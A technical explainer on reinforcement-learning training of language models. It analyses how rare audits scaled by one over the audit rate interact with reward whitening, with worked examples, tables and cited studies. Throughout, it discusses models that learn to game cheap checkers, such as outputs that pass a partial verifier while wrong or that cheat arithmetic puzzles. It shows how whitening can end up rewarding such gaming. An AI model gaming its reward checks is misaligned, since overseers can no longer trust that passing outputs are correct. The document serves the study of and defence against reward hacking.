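# Reward whitening and running normalization with rare, inverse-probability-scaled audit rewards

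## Why audited rewards are divided by the audit rate

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its outputs a numerical reward and adjusting the model's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. For language models, the reward usually comes from a check that is easy to run, such as a unit test, an answer key or another model acting as judge. Such checks accept some wrong outputs, and training tends to make those outputs more likely. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a checker that covered only the last two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% of them were correct.

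A more trustworthy check often exists, such as a full test suite or a human expert, but it costs too much to run on every output. Training can instead run it on a small random fraction of outputs and divide each result by that fraction, so that the results also account for the outputs that weren't checked. If the fraction is 1%, each result is multiplied by 100. Most training code then divides all rewards by an estimate of their standard deviation to keep the size of the updates steady. The two divisions interfere with each other because a few very large rewards inflate the standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks all the other rewards.

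### The reward in the policy gradient

The model in training is a *policy*: given a prompt x, it produces an output y with probability π(y | x), which depends on the model's parameters. Training tries to raise the expected reward by following its gradient, and the usual estimate of that gradient from a batch of N outputs is a sum of reward times score:

g = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ sᵢ, where sᵢ = ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ).

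The *score* sᵢ is the direction in parameter space that makes output i more likely. The term comes from statistics and doesn't mean a grade. The reward Rᵢ determines how far to move along that direction, and a negative reward reverses the move. The sum is linear in each reward, so doubling Rᵢ doubles its term and leaves the others unchanged.

An *audit* is a costly, trusted check of one output. The trainer audits each output at random with a known probability p, the *audit rate*. Every output also gets a cheap *proxy reward* W. Y is the reward the output would have after an audit, which is W if the output passes and W + D if it fails, where the *correction* D is usually negative. The indicator m is 1 if the trainer audits the output and 0 otherwise.

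There are two common ways to build a reward from these pieces. The audited-only form throws the proxy away and gives unaudited outputs nothing:

R = mY/p.

The other form keeps the proxy reward everywhere and adds the correction where an audit found a failure:

The reward is R = W + m(Y − W)/p. This equals W + mD/p for an output that would fail and W for one that would pass.

This is the *audit-scaled reward*. Both forms have the same expectation as a full audit. Hold the output fixed, so that m is the only random quantity, and use the fact that m has expectation p:

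E[mY/p] = pY/p = Y

E[W + m(Y − W)/p] = W + (Y − W) = Y.

Dividing by the audit rate p is an idea from survey sampling, and Horvitz and Thompson (1952) gave the general version in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. A household with a one in a hundred chance of being sampled represents a hundred households. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, consider the result important because it allows units to be sampled with different probabilities while keeping the estimate unbiased, provided those probabilities are known and none of them is zero. Both conditions also apply to audits. If the trainer never audits a certain kind of output, that output keeps its proxy reward, however bad it is. The audit also has to be correct, since dividing by p magnifies any systematic audit error.

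The same identity holds for the gradient. Once the policy has produced an output, its score sᵢ is a fixed vector, so the expectation of Rᵢsᵢ over the random choice of audits is Yᵢsᵢ, and summing over the batch gives exactly the gradient of a fully audited batch. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a version of GRPO, a training method that samples a group of outputs for each prompt and measures each reward against the group's mean. Subtracting a mean is also linear, so the argument still holds. The paper notes that the result applies only to the raw gradient. Gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers such as Adam turn the gradient into a parameter step in a nonlinear way, so the expected step may differ from that of a fully audited batch even when the expected gradient is the same.

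Moya and colleagues use the audited-only form to estimate a slightly different target, the gradient of the probability that the policy produces an accepted but wrong output. Each audited wrong output contributes its score divided by its audit probability, and everything else contributes zero. They then subtract a correction along this direction from the ordinary update. With this correction, correctness on test prompts in the digit task reached 95.2% when a quarter of the accepted outputs were audited and 97.2% when all of them were. Partial auditing can therefore come close to full auditing, at least in a small task at a rate of 25%, but rates near 1% are harder.

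### What the division costs

The running example is a batch of N = 512 outputs. The proxy rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A tenth of all outputs would fail an audit (the *failure rate*, f = 0.1), and failures are independent of the proxy reward. The correction is D = −2, and the audit rate is p = 0.01.

With full auditing, this would be an ordinary problem. About 51 outputs per batch would lose 2 points each, and the average reward would be fD = −0.2. At an audit rate of 1%, the trainer audits about five outputs per batch, and most of them pass. An output that fails and gets caught receives its proxy reward plus −2/0.01, or about −200. We call this large negative reward a *spike*. Each output has probability fp = 0.001 of receiving a spike, so a batch contains 0.51 spikes on average. The chance that a batch contains none is 0.999⁵¹², or about 60%. About 31% of batches contain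 exactly one, and 9% contain two or more.

In most batches, training uses only the proxy reward, and the policy gets no push away from failures. When a spike occurs, its score gets about 200 times the weight of an ordinary output's in the gradient. The average is correct, although no individual batch is close to it. One spike shifts the batch's mean reward by −200/512, or about −0.39, and with an average of 0.51 spikes per batch, the expected shift is about −0.2.

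The variance puts a number on this. Let Z be the part of the reward that comes from audits. It equals D/p with probability fp and zero otherwise, so

E[Z] = fp · D/p = fD

E[Z²] = fp · D²/p² = fD²/p

Var(Z) = fD²/p − (fD)².

Because failures are independent of the proxy reward, the total variance of the audit-scaled reward is Var(W) + fD²/p − (fD)². In the example, this is 1 + 40 − 0.04 = 40.96, which gives a standard deviation of 6.4. With full auditing (p = 1), the variance is 1.36 and the standard deviation is 1.17. When audits are rare, the middle term dominates and the standard deviation is close to |D|√(f/p). It therefore grows in proportion to 1/√p, while the spike grows in proportion to 1/p.

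| Audit rate p | Correction after scaling, D/p | Standard deviation of reward | Mean number of caught failures per batch | Batches with none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −2 | 1.17 | 51.2 | almost 0% |
| 0.1 | −20 | 2.23 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | −200 | 6.40 | 0.51 | 60% |
| 0.001 | −2,000 | 20.0 | 0.05 | 95% |

The independence assumption simplifies the calculation, but an output that games a simple check probably has a higher proxy reward than most. This adds a term equal to 2D times the covariance of W with failure. The term does not depend on p, and with these numbers it is at most 1.2 in size, so it hardly matters next to 40.

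The audited-only form has higher variance in the example. Its variance is E[Y²]/p − (fD)², which is about 140, a standard deviation of 11.8. This form scales up the whole reward of every audited output, so an audited output that passes with an ordinary reward of 1 receives 100. Keeping the proxy reward confines the scaling to the proxy's error, which is small or rare if the proxy is good. From here on, the audited reward in the running example is always proxy plus correction.

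An unbiased estimate can still be a terrible estimate on the occasion when it matters. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, give a toy case with ten units, each with true value 1, where nine have an even chance of observation and the tenth has a chance of 1 in 100,000. With four of the nine observed, the estimated mean is 0.8. If the tenth unit also turns up, the estimate jumps to about 10,000. (The Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of units, jumps far less.)

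Auditing only a small fraction of outputs is often worthwhile for estimating the mean reward, despite the higher variance. At p = 0.01, the variance per output is about 30 times that of full auditing, so equal precision takes about 30 times as many outputs. Only 1% of those need an audit, so the total number of audits is roughly 0.3 times what full auditing requires. This saves money if audits are the main expense. The added variance is a bigger problem in training, because the policy is updated after every batch, before the noise can average out over thirty of them.

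Some evidence suggests that this noise does harm even without division by a standard deviation. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by rewriting the target number. Their correction was also −2, and their audit rate was 0.28, so a caught cheat went from a reward of 1.2 to −5.94. They switched off standard-deviation normalization to keep the gradient unbiased. Cheating fell below 1% of outputs late in training in every run, but accuracy on held-out problems ended 6.1 to 11.8 points below that of a biased but less noisy scheme, which audited whole groups of outputs and gave each caught cheat a fixed penalty. Accuracy with full auditing stayed within about two points of that scheme's in all three seeds. The scaled rewards are meant to give the same expected gradient as a full audit, so the expected gradient is unlikely to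 explain the lower accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute it to the randomness of the estimate and the way it allocates audits, though they have not determined which part of the randomness is responsible. The noise would be larger at an audit rate of 0.01 than at their rate of 0.28.

### Audit rates that vary by output

The identity still holds when each output x has its own audit rate p(x), as long as the trainer knows that rate and divides by it. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how to choose among customer-service setups when a language model grades every case and humans review a few. They show that without this division, if reviews go to the cases that look doubtful, a plain average of the reviewed outcomes can stay biased no matter how many reviews are done, because the reviewed cases are not typical.

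The best audit rates p(x) minimize the variance. Let e(x)² be the expected squared correction, given what the trainer can see before auditing. The only term of the variance that depends on the rates is the average of e(x)²/p(x). If the average audit rate is fixed at p, this term is at least (E[e(x)])²/p by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality when p(x) is proportional to e(x). If every failure gets the same correction D, e(x) is |D| times the square root of the failure probability, so outputs that fail 16 times as often should be audited four times as often.

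Suppose that in the running example some warning sign flags 20% of outputs, and that these contain 80% of the failures. Flagged outputs then fail 40% of the time and the others 2.5% of the time. The best audit rates at the same budget are 2.5% for flagged outputs and 0.625% for the rest. With these rates, the main variance term falls from 40 to 25.6, and the standard deviation of the reward falls from 6.4 to about 5.2. The share of batches without a caught failure drops from 60% to about a third. Most spikes shrink to −80, but a failure caught among the unflagged outputs now receives a larger one, −320.

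This only helps if the warning flag predicts failure. If the flag were pure noise, with both groups failing 10% of the time, the same rates would raise the main term to 54.4, compared with 40 under uniform auditing. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, proposed setting the sampling rate in proportion to a model's uncertainty. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, tested this on a Pew post-election survey, estimating a presidential candidate's approval with a prediction model fitted to too little data. Sampling by the model's uncertainty estimates did worse than sampling uniformly. They propose mixing the uncertainty-based rates with the uniform rate and choosing the mixture with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for errors in that estimate.

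Varying the audit rate gives moderate savings when the error estimates are decent. Ao and colleagues cut total cost by about 48 to 50% relative to uniform auditing in synthetic tests. In training, Li and colleagues tried a related scheme that corrects whole groups of outputs at once, and raised the audit rate for groups in which few outputs had passed the cheap check. Held-out accuracy was 6.8 points higher than under the same scheme with a uniform rate, which recovered most of the loss, but the result comes from a single seed. Uneven rates reduce the reward spikes but don't eliminate them. In the running example, even a good flag leaves the standard deviation at five times that of the proxy reward.

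### Why training code rescales rewards

The length of a gradient step is proportional to the rewards, and the units of a reward are arbitrary. In the two environments that Li and colleagues used, the gap between passing and failing the cheap check was 1.0 in one and 3.0 in the other. With raw rewards and the same learning rate, training in the second would take steps three times as long. The spread of rewards also drifts during training as the policy improves. Dividing by a standard deviation removes most of this variation, so one learning rate can work for many tasks. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

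Dividing audit-scaled rewards by a standard deviation computed from the same batch biases the update. That standard deviation is random and is large exactly when an audit has caught a failure, so the expected value of the divided reward is no longer proportional to the expected reward. Dividing by a fixed number would do no harm, since it only changes the learning rate.

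## What batch whitening does to a batch that contains a spike

*Batch whitening* divides the rewards or advantages in a batch by that batch's own standard deviation, so a single spike changes the divisor for every output in the batch. In the running example, one failure caught at an audit rate of 1% raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 8.9. Whitening then shrinks the spike from −200 to about −22.5, and differences between ordinary outputs to 11% of their usual size. These figures follow from a short calculation and depend on which numbers the training code whitens and how many values it uses to compute the standard deviation.

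### How training code whitens

Current libraries still use a function much like the one in OpenAI's 2019 code for training language models on human preferences. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reproduces that code and prints the function. It takes a set of values and does the following:

1. Compute the mean m of the values.
2. Compute their variance v, the average squared distance from m.
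3. Subtract m from each value and divide by √(v + 10⁻⁸).
4. Optionally, add m back.

The optional step of adding the mean back after whitening restores the batch's original mean, but whitening still rescales each reward's distance from it. Hugging Face gives an example with nine rewards, running from 1.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, whose mean is 1.6 and standard deviation is 0.26. After whitening and adding the mean back, the rewards run from 0.05 to 3.15, and their mean is still 1.6.

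OpenAI's code calls this function twice for each *minibatch*, the part of a batch used for one update. It first whitens the rewards and adds their mean back. It then uses these rewards to compute *advantages*, which measure how much better an output turned out than a second network, the *value model*, predicted. Finally, it whitens the advantages without adding their mean back.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a later OpenAI project on summarization. It treats reward whitening as optional and keeps advantage whitening. Models trained with reward whitening wrote shorter summaries, which the judge, GPT-3.5, preferred less often. At equal summary length, models trained with and without reward whitening did about equally well.

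Adding the mean back may explain some of the shortening, although Huang and colleagues did not test this. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the function whitens the rewards of all tokens together. Suppose that each output has 50 tokens, and that the last token earns a score with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 while the others earn 0. Over all tokens, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.2. Whitening then turns a reward of 0 into (0 − 0.02)/0.2 + 0.02 = −0.08. As long as padding doesn't count, each extra token lowers the output's total reward, and about 60 extra tokens cancel one point of score.

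Most newer code whitens only the advantages. verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, whitens them in PPO (the method OpenAI used) and in two versions of a simpler method called REINFORCE++. Its whitening function skips padding, and verl's *Utilities* lists the same option to add the mean back. For GRPO, verl divides by the group's standard deviation by default, as is usual. Its RLOO and ReMax methods subtract a baseline without dividing.

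A third arrangement subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Hugging Face offers this as a setting in its training library TRL, and cites work that found it more robust than using the group's standard deviation. Swift's *REINFORCE++*, a page from another training library's manual, describes a small difference between two versions. GRPO with batch scaling computes the standard deviation from the original rewards, which includes differences between easy and hard prompts, while REINFORCE++ removes those differences by subtracting the group means first.

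| Code | What it divides | Mean it subtracts | Values behind the standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI 2019, first call | Rewards of tokens | None (added back) | Minibatch |
| OpenAI 2019, second call | Advantages of tokens | Minibatch mean | Minibatch |
| verl, PPO | Advantages of tokens | Batch mean | All output tokens in the batch |
| GRPO, default | One reward per output | Group mean | Group |
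| GRPO, batch scaling | One reward per output | Group mean | Original rewards in the batch |
| REINFORCE++ in Swift | One reward per output | Group mean | Group-centred rewards in the batch |

The whitened quantity often includes more than the score. Many trainers also penalize the policy for drifting from the model it started from. For each token, this *KL penalty* is a coefficient β times the difference between the log probabilities that the two models assign to the token. OpenAI's code adds the penalty to each token's reward before whitening, and verl has a function that does the same. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the last token has a score of 4.50 and all the others have only KL penalties. Fixed penalties are whitened too, such as the reward of −1 that Huang and colleagues give to summaries without an end marker. By default, GRPO in Swift puts the KL penalty in a separate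 term of the loss instead of the reward, so whitening doesn't affect it.

### The effect of one spike on the mean and variance

Suppose a batch has one reward per output, R₁ to R_N, with mean R̄ and standard deviation σ. An audit catches a failure and adds S = D/p to the reward of output j. Only one term in the sum changes, so the mean moves from R̄ to R̄ + S/N.

The variance equals the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The mean of the squares rises by (2SRⱼ + S²)/N, and the square of the mean rises by 2SR̄/N + S²/N². The difference between the two gives the new variance:

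σ_S² = σ² + 2S(Rⱼ − R̄)/N + S²(N − 1)/N².

*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a group of outputs to one prompt. The middle term depends on whether the failed output had a high or low proxy reward, and it is small here. The last term grows with the square of S and exceeds the original variance once |S| is above about σ√N, which is 22.6 in the running example. A plain correction of −2 adds less than 0.01 to the variance, while a correction of −200 adds 78. Once the last term dominates, the standard deviation is roughly |S|/√N.

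### Why the spike cannot exceed √(N − 1)

Call the whitened values z₁ to z_N. Whatever the rewards were, these values sum to zero and their squares sum to N. Pick any one of them, zⱼ. The other N − 1 values must sum to −zⱼ. Numbers with a given sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so the squares of the others add up to at least zⱼ²/(N − 1). Therefore

zⱼ² + zⱼ²/(N − 1) ≤ N, which simplifies to zⱼ² ≤ N − 1.

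In a batch of N outputs, no whitened value can exceed √(N − 1) in absolute value, and a value reaches this cap only if all the others are equal. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the cap as 2.65 for 8 outputs and 15.97 for 256. For 512 outputs it is 22.60. verl computes the variance with N − 1 in the denominator instead of N, which lowers the cap to (N − 1)/√N, or 22.58 for 512 outputs. If the code adds the mean back, the final value can exceed the cap by the size of that mean.

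A large spike ends up almost exactly at the cap. Its distance from the new mean is about |S|(N − 1)/N, and the standard deviation is about |S|√(N − 1)/N. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation cancels |S| and leaves √(N − 1). Every other output lies about |S|/N from the new mean, so its whitened value tends to 1/√(N − 1) with the opposite sign to the spike's.

The *contrast* between two ordinary outputs i and k is the difference between their whitened rewards, (Rᵢ − Rₖ)/σ_S. The spike doesn't change the numerator, but the denominator grows with |S|, so the contrast tends to zero. Li, Tian and colleagues proved all these limits and measured the loss of contrast on saved rewards.

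### The running example

If the failed output has an average proxy reward, the middle term of the variance is zero. In that case, at p = 0.01, S is −200 and the new variance is 1 + 40,000 × 511/512² = 78.97. At p = 0.001, S is −2,000 and the last term is a hundred times larger.

| Batch of 512 | Standard deviation | Whitened spike | Average of the other outputs | Contrast kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
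| No spike | 1 | none | 0 | 100% |
| One spike of −200 (p = 0.01) | 8.89 | −22.46 | +0.044 | 11% |
| One spike of −2,000 (p = 0.001) | 88.3 | −22.60 | +0.044 | 1.1% |

Whitening removes nearly all of the 1/p factor, which was meant to compensate for the rarity of audits. A failure caught at an audit rate of 0.001 is ten times as rare as one caught at 0.01, but gets almost the same whitened reward.

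Whitening divides every deviation in the batch by the same number, so the spike is still 200 times as large as an ordinary difference of 1. But the difference between a good output and a bad one moves the policy only about a ninth as far as it would in a batch without a spike. The spike accounts for 504 of the 512 units in the sum of squared whitened rewards, and the other 511 outputs account for the remaining 8.

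The small positive push on the other outputs can turn a negative whitened reward positive. At p = 0.01, the spike lowers the batch mean by 0.39 standard deviations of the proxy reward, so outputs up to that far below the average proxy reward now get a positive whitened reward. If the proxy rewards follow a normal distribution, that is about 15% of the batch. At p = 0.001, the mean falls by 3.9 standard deviations, and practically every unaudited output gets a positive whitened reward.

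Everything else in the whitened quantity shrinks too. With the β = 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used, a spike of −200 makes the KL penalty as weak as β = 0.0056 would in a normal batch. The penalty of −1 for a missing end marker falls to about −0.11. OpenAI's code adjusts β during training according to how far the policy has drifted, but with its published settings β changes by at most about 1% per batch (if each of the 512 outputs counts as one step), which is much too slow to offset a sudden ninefold drop.

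If the KL penalty is a separate term of the loss, it keeps its full strength while the proxy signal drops to 11%. For that one batch, the pull back toward the original model is therefore nine times as strong relative to the proxy reward. Neither placement keeps the balance the trainer chose when setting β, but when the penalty is part of the reward, it at least shrinks together with the proxy reward.

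### Smaller batches and groups

Once the spike dominates, the standard deviation is roughly |S|/√N, so a spike reduces contrast more in a small set of outputs than in a large one, though it affects fewer outputs in the small set. The table shows the effect of a single spike of −200 when the code computes its statistics over sets of different sizes.

| Outputs in the set | Chance of at least one spike | Standard deviation with one spike | Whitened spike | Contrast kept |
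| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.8% | 66.1 | −2.65 | 1.5% |
| 64 | 6% | 24.8 | −7.93 | 4% |
| 512 | 40% | 8.89 | −22.5 | 11% |
| 4,096 | 98% | 3.28 | −60.9 | 30% |

Splitting the batch of 512 into eight minibatches and whitening each separately limits the loss of contrast to the minibatch that contains the spike. The other seven keep their full contrast, so the average over the batch is 88% instead of 11%. But the cap on the caught failure falls from 22.6 to 7.9. OpenAI's code shuffles the batch before each pass over it, so the spike affects different outputs each time. The same trade-off can arise without the trainer choosing it when the batch is spread over several GPUs and each GPU computes its own statistics, because N is then the number of outputs on that GPU.

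Standard GRPO goes furthest in this direction. With groups of eight, a caught failure gets an advantage of −2.65, the other seven outputs for that prompt get about +0.38 each, and the rest of the batch doesn't change. The failure weighs less than three times as much as an ordinary output in another group, although dividing by p was supposed to make it weigh 200 times as much.

Combining group means with a batch-level standard deviation creates a different problem. The spike lowers its group's mean by 25, so the other seven outputs each end up about 25 above the mean. In the REINFORCE++ version, the standard deviation over the batch is about 8.3 (assuming prompts have the same average proxy reward). The failure gets an advantage of −21 and its seven neighbours get about +3 each, while a difference of 1 between ordinary outputs elsewhere becomes 0.12. Training therefore pushes the policy strongly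 toward seven outputs mainly because they answer the same prompt as a caught failure. With a mean taken over the whole batch, the positive offset is spread over the other 511 outputs, at 0.044 each.

### Rewards attached to tokens

PPO code usually whitens values for individual tokens. Suppose each of the 512 outputs has 50 tokens, with the reward on the last token and zero on the others. The code then whitens M = 25,600 values. Apart from omitting the KL penalties, this example is close to the setup of Huang and colleagues, who used batches of 512 outputs with up to 53 tokens each.

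Most of these values are zero, so the variance without a spike is 1/50 = 0.02, and the standard deviation is 0.141. A spike of −200 adds about 40,000/25,600 = 1.56 to the variance. The standard deviation again rises by a factor of 8.9, to 1.26, and the contrast again falls to 11%. But the cap is now √25,599, or 160, and the whitened spike is −159.

The higher cap doesn't help the audited signal. Without a spike, a difference of 1 between two final rewards becomes 1/0.141 = 7.07 after whitening, because the many zeros make the standard deviation small. The cap is still 22.6 times this difference. Whitening over tokens multiplies everything by about √50, which amounts to a higher learning rate, and whitening the advantages later removes this factor.

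Other ways of distributing the reward over tokens change the cap. PPO code typically passes a reward back to earlier tokens with weights that shrink by a constant factor per token, 0.95 in the setup of Huang and colleagues. If the value model predicts zero everywhere, the advantage of the last token can then reach about 50. verl's REINFORCE++ baseline copies one score to every token of an output before whitening, so the cap for an output with T tokens is √(M/T − 1). This is √(N − 1) again when all outputs have the same length, but long and short failures have different effects.

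| Placement of the reward (25,600 tokens in total) | Cap | Whitened spike | Contrast kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last token only | 160 | −159 | 11% |
| Passed back with factor 0.95, value at the last token | 50 | −50 | 11% |
| Copied to all tokens, failed output has 50 tokens | 22.6 | −22.5 | 11% |
| Copied to all tokens, failed output has 10 tokens | 50.6 | −49 | 25% |
| Copied to all tokens, failed output has 250 tokens | 10.1 | −10.1 | 5% |

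When every token receives the score, a longer failed output adds more copies of the spike to the variance. A caught failure of 250 tokens therefore reduces the contrast more than one of 10 tokens does, and each of its tokens gets a smaller penalty.

Whitening the rewards, as OpenAI's code does in its first call, can also make the value model inaccurate, because that model learns to predict whitened rewards. If it has learned mainly from batches without a spike, it predicts about 7 for a prompt on which outputs usually earn a proxy reward of 1. In a batch with a spike, the same proxy reward of 1 becomes 0.8 after whitening. The advantage is then about −6, although the output earned the usual reward. verl avoids this in PPO because it computes the value model's targets before it whitens the advantages. Its value model therefore trains on rewards in their original units, including the full −200.

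### Batches with many spikes

A batch can contain more than one caught failure. If k of N outputs receive the same spike S, independently of their proxy rewards, the share of spikes is q = k/N and the variance is about

σ² + S²q(1 − q).

The argument for the cap also applies to k equal values and gives √(N/k − 1) for each. Two spikes in the batch of 512 each get −15.9, compared with −22.5 for a single spike, and the contrast falls to 8%. The whitened penalty for a failure therefore depends on how many other failures the audits happened to catch in the same batch.

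In a very large batch, the share of spikes is close to fp, and the standard deviation is close to that of the whole reward distribution, which grows like 1/√p as p falls. The contrast is the inverse of the standard deviation, so it shrinks like √p, and cutting the audit rate by a factor of ten divides the contrast by about 3.2. At p = 0.01, a batch of 51,200 outputs contains about 51 spikes and has a standard deviation of 6.4. It keeps 16% of the contrast, and each caught failure receives about −31 after whitening. At p = 0.001, a batch of 512,000 outputs also contains about 51 spikes, but it keeps 5% of the contrast, and each caught failure receives about −100.

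In a batch with exactly one spike, the same cut in p reduces the contrast almost tenfold, from 11% to 1.1%. But such batches also become rarer as p falls. The next table shows the average contrast over all batches of 512, with and without spikes, alongside the contrast for very large batches.

| Audit rate p | Batches of 512 with at least one spike | Average contrast, batches of 512 | Contrast, very large batches |
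| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 99% | 47% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 64% | 16% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 95% | 5% |

Larger batches normally make training signals less noisy, but when audits are rare, nearly every large batch contains a spike, and whitening then shrinks the ordinary signal. At p = 0.001 with batches of 512, whitening removes almost all of the ordinary signal from one batch in twenty and none from the others. With very large batches, it removes 95% from every update. A higher learning rate could compensate for that, because the standard deviation hardly varies from one large batch to the next. It can't compensate with batches of 512, where the standard deviation jumps between 1 and 88 depending on whether an audit caught a failure.

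## Why whitening makes an unbiased audited reward biased

The case for audit-scaled rewards rests on a short argument:

1. Averaged over the random choice of audits, each output's reward equals the reward that a full audit would give it.
2. The update is linear in the rewards.
3. So the average update equals that of a full audit.

Whitening leaves the first premise intact but breaks the second, because each reward now also appears in the denominator, through the standard deviation, and the resulting ratio is not linear in the rewards. Li and colleagues point out that their proof fails once the trainer divides by a group's standard deviation. In *PAIR*, Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026) report the same limit for a method that saves compute by finishing only some of the answers a model has started. The method weights each pair of finished answers by one over the probability of finishing both.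 They prove that this reproduces the gradient of the full set on average, but their theorem excludes updates that divide by a random standard deviation.

### Constant, lagged and same-batch scales

Take an output that would fail an audit, and let σ be the scale that the normalizer applies to its batch. The output receives its correction D/p only if an audit catches it, which happens with probability p. Its expected correction after the division is

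p × (D/p) × E[1/σ | caught] = D × E[1/σ | caught].

The audit rate cancels, as intended, leaving the average of 1/σ over the batches in which this output was audited. Whitening turns a difference of 1 between two proxy rewards into an average difference of E[1/σ], taken over practically all batches. The correction keeps its intended weight relative to the proxy only if these two averages are equal.

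With a *constant scale* they are equal, and the division changes only the step size. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner for self-driving cars this way, subtracting the mean reward of each group of simulated trajectories and dividing by a fixed number.

A *lagged scale* is computed only from data that preceded the batch, so the batch's audits cannot affect it. Given everything before the batch, σ is a constant, and both averages equal 1/σ. The expected step then has the same direction as a fully audited step from the same parameters, although its length depends on the past. This guarantee covers only single steps. A spike can raise the scale for later batches and shorten their steps, so the run may follow a different path from one with a constant scale. A lagged scale also doesn't cap the spike, which enters the gradient at its full −200/σ.

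Some running scales are nearly lagged. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026), which trains vision models to give coherent probabilities, keeps 99% of the old scale at each update and adds 1% of the current standard deviation. If the running example used this rule with an old scale of 1 and updated the scale before dividing, a spike of −200 would raise the divisor to about 1.08, compared with 8.9 under batch whitening. The current batch still affects the divisor slightly, so a small bias remains.

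With a *same-batch scale*, σ is large exactly when an audit has caught a failure. In the running example at p = 0.01, 1/σ averages 0.64 over all batches but 0.098 over batches in which an audit caught a given output. The correction therefore has about 15% of its intended weight relative to the proxy.

Suppose a batch contains two outputs, and one games the proxy to score 1 point higher than the other. It would fail an audit, which subtracts 2/p points at audit rate p, so on average its reward is 1 point below the other's at any audit rate. Whitening two unequal numbers gives +1 and −1, however far apart they are. (Dividing by N − 1 in the variance gives ±0.71 instead.) The gaming output therefore gets −1 if it is audited and +1 otherwise, which averages to 1 − 2p. That is +0.98 at an audit rate of 1%, compared with −1 under full auditing. The average has the wrong sign at every audit rate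 below one half.

*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) describes the same loss of information in a method that perturbs a model's parameters at random and compares the resulting rewards. With two perturbations, whitening makes the update equally large whether the rewards differ slightly or hugely.

Larger groups can also get the sign wrong. Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, studies a choice between two actions. Action A always earns 0.9. Action B earns 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so it usually does slightly better than A but is worse on average. B resembles an output that games the check and occasionally gets caught. A policy that starts by choosing each action half the time should move toward A. If the trainer only subtracts the group mean, the policy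 does so at every group size. If the trainer also divides by the group's standard deviation, the expected update favors B in groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and A in groups of 32 and 64.

Gupta's main result concerns groups in which every use of action B receives the same random draw. Sharing the draw leaves the reward distribution of each single output unchanged. The whitened update then follows the probability that B's reward is higher than A's minus the probability that it is lower. B's reward is higher 80% of the time, so the update favors B at every group size, including 64.

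The same problem arises when a trainer chooses between auditing whole groups and auditing single outputs. With a linear update, the choice affects only the noise, because each output's average reward is the same either way. Li and colleagues work out a case with 16 outputs, eight of which cheat, an audit rate of 0.4 and a fixed reward of −11.5 for a caught cheat. They measure the push on cheating as the sum of the cheating outputs' whitened rewards divided by the group size, so a positive push reinforces cheating. The expected push is +0.03 if the trainer audits the whole group together and −0.15 if it audits outputs independently.

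### The bias in the running example

Whitening preserves proportions within a batch, so the bias comes from combining batches. Of 1,000 batches at p = 0.01, about 599 contain no spike, 307 contain one and 94 contain more. The 599 batches without a spike push the policy along the proxy at full strength. All the corrections fall in the other 401, where whitening divides the rewards by at least 8.9.

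Without whitening, a proxy difference of 1 adds up to 1,000 over these batches, and the corrections add up to about −102,400. With whitening, the totals are about 641 and −10,000. Whitening therefore shrinks the proxy signal by 36% and the corrections by 90%.

The next table repeats this calculation for other audit rates, with the spread of the proxy rewards fixed at 1. The last column is the *effective correction*, the value of D that would give the same balance between correction and proxy if the scale were constant.

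| Audit rate p | Expected correction per batch, not whitened | Expected correction per batch, whitened | Average contrast kept | Effective correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −102 | −88 | 86% | −2.0 |
| 0.1 | −102 | −44 | 47% | −1.8 |
| 0.01 | −102 | −10 | 64% | −0.31 |
| 0.001 | −102 | −1.1 | 95% | −0.023 |

The bias depends on how much the divisor varies with the audit results, not on how much whitening shrinks the rewards overall. At an audit rate of 0.1, whitening removes more than half of the ordinary signal, but the balance between proxy and correction is almost right. Nearly every batch contains spikes, about five on average, so the divisor is large for both. At a rate of 0.001, whitening leaves the proxy signal nearly intact but removes almost all of the correction.

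This bias can make training encourage outputs that it would discourage under full auditing. Suppose the policy finds a type of output that exploits the proxy, scoring 1 point above average on it, but always fails an audit. With full auditing, the output's reward ends up 1 point below average, so training discourages it. At p = 0.01 with whitening, the proxy adds 0.64 on average and the correction subtracts 0.20. The expected whitened reward is about +0.44, so training encourages the output. In this example, the expected reward changes sign at an audit rate of about 2.7%.

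Large batches are the usual remedy for a noisy standard deviation. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who introduced REINFORCE++, prove that whitening within a group biases the advantages because the centered reward and the standard deviation depend on each other. They recommend computing the standard deviation over the whole batch, where they say it is nearly constant with 1,024 or more outputs.

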